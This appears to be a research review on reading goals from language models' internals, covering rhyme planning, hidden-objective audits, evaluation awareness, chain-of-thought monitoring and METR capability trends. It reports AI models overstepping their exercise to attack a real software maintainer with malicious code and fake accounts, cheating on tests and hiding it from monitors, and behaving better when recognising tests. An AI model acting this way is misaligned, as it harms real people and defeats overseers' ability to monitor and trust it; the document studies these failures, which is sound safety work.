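Their best-known example is a rhyming couplet. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" backwards, the graph led to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it got to the last word.

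When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". The same edit had no effect when made anywhere else in the text. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

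This is better evidence of a goal representation than the grid probes, because the features represent an outcome several words ahead, and changing them alters both that outcome and the words leading to it.

Researchers are less sure how common such plans are. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

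### Does planning grow with model size?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that the couplet evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model outsiders cannot inspect. Several groups have since looked for planning in models that anyone can download. They agree that planning tends to strengthen as models get larger, but disagree about how large a model has to be before it plans.

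*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A model's representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also to write something that leads up to it (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but this doesn't meet the second condition, because the model does not need Austin in order to write "is".

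A better test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", because the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen traced five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely where a model had wrongly written "a". The middle-sized models therefore had some of the mechanism for planning but often failed to activate it.

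Rhyming couplets were a harder test. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the second line a new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan their rhymes forwards but do little backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words that lead up to it.

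Maar and colleagues found planning in much smaller models. They tested 23, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding a steering vector at the end of a couplet's first line to change the rhyme of the second. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the model chose the earlier words in the line to fit the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and larger models generally did better.

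Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line changes what the second line has to rhyme with. Even a model that improvises would then choose a different rhyme, just as editing the cheese channels redirected the maze agent without changing its goal of reaching the cheese. The gap-filling test is better evidence of planning because it concerns the words between the two rhyming words.

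Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the line break with the rhyming word. In three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, the effect was close to zero, even though probes could predict the rhyme there too. Those models continued to rely on the rhyming word. They included Llama 3.1 70B, which is larger than Gemma 3 27B, so size alone does not determine whether a model plans at the line break.

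Whether a model plans also depends on the type of task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which it would do. It sometimes planned towards a wrong answer.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning is patchy. When a model learns to predict existing text, the training program always supplies the correct previous words. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is still given the "an" before it, so failing to plan does little harm to its predictions. Models that learn by reinforcement from their own outputs have to continue from the words they have already chosen, so they may be under more pressure to plan.

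### When the model represents a better move and does not make it

In the grid situations that Luo and colleagues studied, a probe often identified the best move while the model favoured a worse one. The grids were five squares wide. At each step the model was shown only the four squares next to it, although its prompt kept a record of what it had been shown before. The models often went in circles, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, stepped back and forth between the same squares in 81% of its runs.

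The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal on the map revealed so far. A linear probe could rank the moves by value, even when the best route began with a detour that a simple distance-based rule would miss. The model was right and the probe wrong in fewer than 2% of situations.

They found the same pattern in a simulated online shop, where the model had to buy a product that matched a description. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the final rewards. In 40% to 44% of cases, the probe picked the better product while the model preferred the worse one. The reverse happened in 8% to 13% of cases.

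Pushing activations along a probe's direction can fail to change a model's choice, as a made-up example with two activations shows. Suppose the activations naturally change by (1, 3) when a move becomes one step better. A probe can predict the move's value perfectly from the first activation alone, so its direction might be (1, 0). If later layers use only the second activation to choose the move, adding (1, 0) will raise the probe's output without changing the choice, while adding (1, 3) will change both.

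Luo and colleagues estimated the natural change from pairs of situations, such as the same grid with a square blocked and then free. They fitted a table of weights *B* so that

change in activations ≈ B × change in value

and then used *B* to compute an edit that favours whichever move the probe ranks highest. They applied the edit as the models worked through 100 new grids.

| Model | Probe right and model wrong | Grids solved without the edit | Grids solved with the edit |
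|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59 | 68 |

The edit also increased the average reward in the shop for all three models. The larger models' gains on the grids are small for a test of 100, but together the results suggest that the activations contain useful information that the models don't fully use without the edit.

### From "represents" to "pursues"

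A model may not pursue an outcome even if its activations represent that outcome or which actions would bring it about. Luo and colleagues' experiment tested this directly. In at least a third of the grid situations, the model did not choose the most valuable move, although its activations contained information about the moves' values.

Other studies have found similar gaps. In three cases, Okcu and colleagues' model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they could have by acting on the beliefs recovered from their activations. They also earned less than they could have by acting on the beliefs they stated in words, so the gap appears even without using a probe to read their beliefs.

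*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap between the medical hazards a probe could detect inside Qwen2.5-7B and those the model flagged in its written answers. The probe ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the second is a detection rate that depends on how readily the model flags a case. The model did miss many hazards that the probe could pick out, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

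Someone defending the inference could reply that the probes recover something the models never use as a value or a belief, so these are not real cases of representing an outcome without pursuing it. That may be right, but researchers would then need more than a successful probe to show that a model represents an outcome in the relevant sense, and the inference would be no easier to use.

A representation may affect behaviour without determining it, as with Leela's look-ahead. At the line break in the couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", so someone who had found only the "habit" features would have wrongly predicted that the next line would end in "habit".

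### Goals for one prompt and lasting dispositions

A model that heads for the goal square is following an instruction in its prompt, and it will write a poem if the next prompt asks for one. Such a prompted goal exists in the activations while the model processes that text. A lasting disposition is a tendency that training has built into the weights, so it would show up across many prompts, including some that ask for something else. An example would be a tendency to subtly promote the developer's products whatever the user asked.

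Nearly all of the internal evidence from the grids, the shop and the couplets concerns goals that came from the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to write "rabbit" because it had to rhyme with the previous line, and nothing suggests that it has a lasting goal involving rabbits. Its lasting traits are more general, such as the ability to aim for a rhyme and the tendency to do so when someone asks for a couplet. Following instructions is also a lasting disposition, but finding the goal that one instruction produced reveals little about how widely the model follows instructions or what might override that tendency.

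The model's attraction to the useless key comes closest to evidence of a lasting disposition that conflicts with a prompt. The proposed explanation is an association left over from training. However, the evidence is purely behavioural, because the map probes had no category for keys. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested to the model that the key mattered. Researchers could test this by renaming the object, or by checking whether keys also distract the model in tasks that don't resemble a grid.

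Lasting dispositions, such as hidden goals, are harder to trace than planned rhymes. An attribution graph for a couplet starts from a single word, but Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal might influence many answers without ever producing a word that reveals it. They propose tracing backwards from broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the action, and little work has tried this. The search is easier to judge when researchers have planted an objective in the model, because someone knows what there is to find.

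## Can researchers tell which goal a frontier model was pursuing?

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective without revealing it. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to identify it by investigating the model.

### A search with an answer key

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters, and a chatbot can earn higher scores by exploiting its biases. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it on conversations in which an assistant exploited 47 of the biases, whether or not users would have wanted that.

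The model also exploited the other five, although none of the conversations had shown it doing so. A general tendency to do whatever reward models rate highly, according to the documents, would explain this, whereas forty-seven separate habits would not.

Two of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking activations into features, and both quickly found features related to bias in reward models. A third team had no autoencoder, but it had the training data and could sample text from the model without restrictions. It wrote the start of the model's reply as private notes about something the model should remember not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the objective. The fourth team could only send ordinary prompts and failed to find the objective.

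A sparse autoencoder resembles the transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace rhymes, but instead of imitating part of the model it tries to reproduce the activations it receives, using only a few features from a very long list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and each entry of *f* is the strength of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

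L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features the autoencoder uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers also limit the length of each feature's direction in W_dec, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild some activations from three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1, leaving a squared error of 0.1, or from a single feature with strength 3, leaving a squared error of 0.4. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 2.1 and 1.9, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the three features.

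An autoencoder's training loss does not measure whether its features are meaningful, so researchers have to check whether each one stands for something recognisable, as they do with a transcoder's features. When Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques on a model whose goal they already knew, autoencoder features and searches of the training data did best. Keyword searches worked only for someone who already knew roughly what to look for.

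Lindsey and colleagues also studied this model, and found that features for the planted biases were active whenever it answered as the assistant, whatever the topic. This is internal evidence of a lasting disposition, which the rhyming couplets could not provide. But the audit was easier than a real one would be, because the training documents described the biases in plain words. A goal that emerged by accident would probably not be described in the training documents.

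### Looking inside compared with asking

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Its main results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to mannerisms, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

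An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the human teams. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also worked without access to the model's internals. One made the audited model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other supplied the first words of its replies.

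Tools that read or edited activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the more robust of two kinds of training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. A steering vector for honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

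Internal tools still helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, though it detected it in 15 with each of two outside tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the agent, and a more capable one might make better use of the same features.

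Many tests of this kind also favour questioning, because internal methods can add nothing if the model reveals its goal when asked. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by comparing models whose explanations of their own behaviour are faithful, missing or misleading. Questioning matched or beat every internal method when the explanations were faithful. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each part of the input would alter the answer, had the advantage. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested models with planted clinical biases, auditors who could only question a model succeeded more often when it voiced its bias more openly, with a correlation of 0.79. These audits may therefore be a poor guide to auditing a model that hides a goal well.

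Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find in a model's activations, because narrow extra training leaves concentrated traces there. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked at behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

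Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments. They showed an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to a sparse autoencoder, or to either of two other tools that describe activations in words, did not improve the predictions.

The tools nearly always picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but missed the connection between them, which is what researchers need to identify a motive. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. These results do not count against methods that intervene on activations, because the predictors could only read activations. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

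### When a model recognises the test

When a model is about to be released, researchers have no confirmed record of its goals to check their conclusions against. Developers mostly rely on tempting the model to misbehave in invented scenarios and counting how often it does. In 2025 Anthropic found that measured misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 0%. The model's activations contained a representation of being tested, and when the researchers suppressed it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

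Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is strong evidence that this awareness can affect results, because it changed the representation while keeping the scenario the same. Some of the model's good behaviour evidently depended on that awareness. The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users, who seldom put it in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. The edit may also have left some awareness in place, or disrupted something else that kept the model's behaviour in check. Nor does the experiment identify the model's goal, because two models could both reach 8% for different reasons. One might have a goal it had avoided pursuing in tests, while the other might become careless once it no longer recognized a scenario as a test.

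### Motive in the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had to investigate a model's motive after the model had acted. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

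Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

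In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". This suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that the model was trying to complete its exercise and wrongly believed the maintainer was part of it. The maze agent made the same kind of mistake when researchers edited its cheese channels and it walked to the wrong square. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

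Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing the information the model had. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model continue from each version of the summary, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

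If a false belief had been driving the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. When given about four clarifications about the victim, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When given all 16, it still continued the attack, or preparations for it, in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

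Most of the other models in the comparison also sometimes attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt a real person. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and considered 15 kinds plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated a date in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it only came into use in June 2026.

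All of these invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and less capable Anthropic models used fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which its conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task acceptably. The difference between models is stronger evidence for this than the fact that the invalid arguments all favored one side. The maintainer was real, and bad arguments for a true conclusion are harder to spot, so the researchers may have missed invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Asking the same questions about a simulated maintainer would be a useful check.

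To see whether the behaviour was a one-off, the institute tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
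| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8's rate might have been higher if it hadn't usually run out of room for its reasoning before the exercise ended. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored perfectly, but someone who had read their reasoning would trust GPT-5.5 less, because it might attack if attacking were easier.

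This work gave the institute good evidence that a simple false belief did not explain the attack. Its researchers think the model was probably trying to complete the task it was given, and suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they did not have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

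They also could not determine why Anthropic's later models attacked less. Those models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases. Either better training or greater suspicion could explain the lower attack rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which was responsible.

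It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as real while it wrote that the maintainer was not. The same transcript could have come from a model that represented the truth but wrote something else, or from one whose own reasoning had led it to believe a falsehood. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify the reasoning and the answers.

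### Reading words that a model does not write

Anthropic's researchers introduced a tool in 2026 that might help with questions like this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates activations from the middle of a model into words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute a table of numbers:

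J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative describes how much each final activation would change if someone slightly changed each activation at layer ℓ. E is the average over positions in the text and over 1,000 varied prompts. To read a list of activations, researchers then compute

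lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying by J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers. The function "norm" rescales the result, W_U is the model's own table for converting final activations into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

Averaging across prompts separates general links from accidental ones. Suppose one direction in the activations raises the score for "fake" by 2 in almost every prompt, while another raises it by 5 in a text about banknotes and lowers it by 5 in a text about jewellery. After averaging, the first direction is still linked to "fake", but the second is not, because its effects cancel out.

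When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that were not in the model's output. It also sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and suppressing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. This result agrees with the earlier Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

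The researchers also tried the lens on two models with planted misbehaviour. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one trained to cater to reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words could give an auditor a good lead, but the list doesn't show how they relate to each other. If "real" and "fake" both appeared while Mythos 5 was planning its attack, an auditor couldn't tell from the list which one the model applied to the maintainer.

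The evidence on the lens's reliability is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that it will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and that it will miss important things and raise many false alarms. In *How to train your model organism*, the lens revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more about a planted racial bias in models that were more accurate at their clinical task (+0.49). The gender-bias result is worrying for auditors, because a developer is more likely to release a model that still chats well.

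The method itself also has limits. The basic lens covers only concepts that the model can write as a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A reader commenting on the same review adds that the lens shows the variables in a computation but not how the model computes them.

Much of what a model does also bypasses the representations the lens can read. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers edited these representations while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. The edit made Claude name Victor Hugo, a French writer, in answer to a question that depended on the language, but Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish. A goal that worked as an automatic habit, like this fluency, might never appear in the readout. The maze agent's preference for moving up and right would be such a goal.

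Researchers could still learn something about Mythos 5 by applying the lens to the institute's edited summaries. They could check whether a representation of the maintainer as real grew stronger with each clarification while the model kept attacking. If it did, they could strengthen the representation further and see whether the attack stopped. If the attack continued, that would suggest that the model had the relevant information and did not act on it, much as Luo and colleagues found on their grids.

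### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker check

For now, most evidence about a frontier model's intentions comes from its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers usually reward a model for its final answer without directly grading the reasoning before it, so the reasoning may reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) finds that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

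In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. The researchers then rewarded the programming model for reasoning that the monitor did not flag. With enough of this training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

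Mythos 5 poses a different problem for monitors, because its visible reasoning presented a harmful action as legitimate. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. Reasoning can also leave out the harm. In the institute's replays of the July incident, models mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

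A model that doesn't mention a harm may never have considered it, or may have represented it without writing about it, and a monitor that reads only text cannot distinguish the two cases. The J-lens findings show that the second case can occur. Okcu and colleagues also found that a model's choice of move was often settled hundreds of tokens before the model stated one.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts for *Loss of Oversight* about how such checks might fail as AI systems change. Taylor personally thought that today's methods can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, or find a planted goal that the model is aware of. But Taylor also thought that researchers might be playing on "easy-mode", and that both tasks would get harder as models become better at evading oversight and understanding their situation.

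By late 2026 the second of these was already interfering with tests. In 24% of runs across the 100 simulated exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs. The institute left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation so often.

A model's suspicions about its setting can make it behave worse or better in a test. It may attack more readily if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real victim, but it may hold back if it suspects a test of its alignment. Researchers cannot ignore misbehaviour by models that think they are in a simulation, because models also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that models wrote about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They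 recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is simulated.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean record loses its value when a model holds back in tests it recognises. Suppose a model with a bad goal recognises each test with probability *r* and then always behaves well. When it does not recognise the test, it misbehaves with probability *m*. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is

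(1 − m(1 − r))ⁿ

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. Over 100 tests, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of a perfect record if it never recognises a test, a 0.6% chance if it recognises half of them, and a 61% chance if it recognises 95%. In the last case, a perfect record is weak evidence about the model's goal. The calculation understates the chance of a perfect record if a model that recognises one test in a set tends to recognise the rest.

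Making the tests more realistic would lower *r*. Researchers can also try to lower it by finding the model's internal representation of being tested and suppressing it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Behavioural testing then depends on interpretability, because researchers have to know that they have found all of the model's awareness of being tested and disturbed nothing else. In Sonnet 4.5, the rise to 8% showed that the edit had changed something that affected the model's behaviour. If the rate had stayed at 0%, researchers could not have told whether the model was well behaved or the edit had failed to suppress its awareness.

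## How fast are capabilities growing, and can understanding be compared with them?

Claude Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute published its study of the model's July attack in October, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Researchers often finish studying a frontier model after a newer one has replaced it, so whether they can keep up depends partly on how fast models improve.

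### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. It does not measure how long the model itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

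To estimate a horizon, METR first pays professionals to attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and averages the successful times. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero.

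GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures determine the curve, with α at about 4.01 and β at about 0.565. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

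### Ten times longer each year

GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

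METR updated its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented results from a new set of tasks. Some of these would take people far longer than anything in the old set, and others are more open-ended. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months. A year contains 12/3.6, or 3.33, such periods, so horizons grow by a factor of

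2^(12/3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

Applying the same arithmetic to older estimates from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how much the pace has increased.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

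### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test together, much as an examiner might compare students who sat different exams. Nguyen and Fithian point out that because the index isn't tied to human working time, it can draw on many more benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

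Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The previous record was 169. Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain represents about four months of progress. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, a model that scores 174 is not twice as capable as one that scores 87, and the yearly rise can't be read as a percentage.

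Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that the scores of the company's models rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

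### Uncertain horizons, steadier growth

Any single horizon is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the old task set had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Before the November update, METR called all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It had no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those. Choices in the analysis affect the results more as fewer tasks remain that are hard for the models. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had reduced recent horizons by up to 20%.

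*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

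This is what the mathematics leads one to expect. If every horizon *H* is wrong by the same factor *k*, then

log₂(kH) = log₂ k + log₂ H

and the whole trend line shifts up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can alter the doubling time. Such an error is possible. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), repeats a colleague's observation that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler was also unable to test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

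AI systems' time horizons can double at a steady rate while the difficulty of the tasks they can do rises unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to the data equally well, but their predictions for the future differ greatly.

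### Real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow and a program that scores the result. Agents do worse on messier work. They also do much worse in some other domains, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

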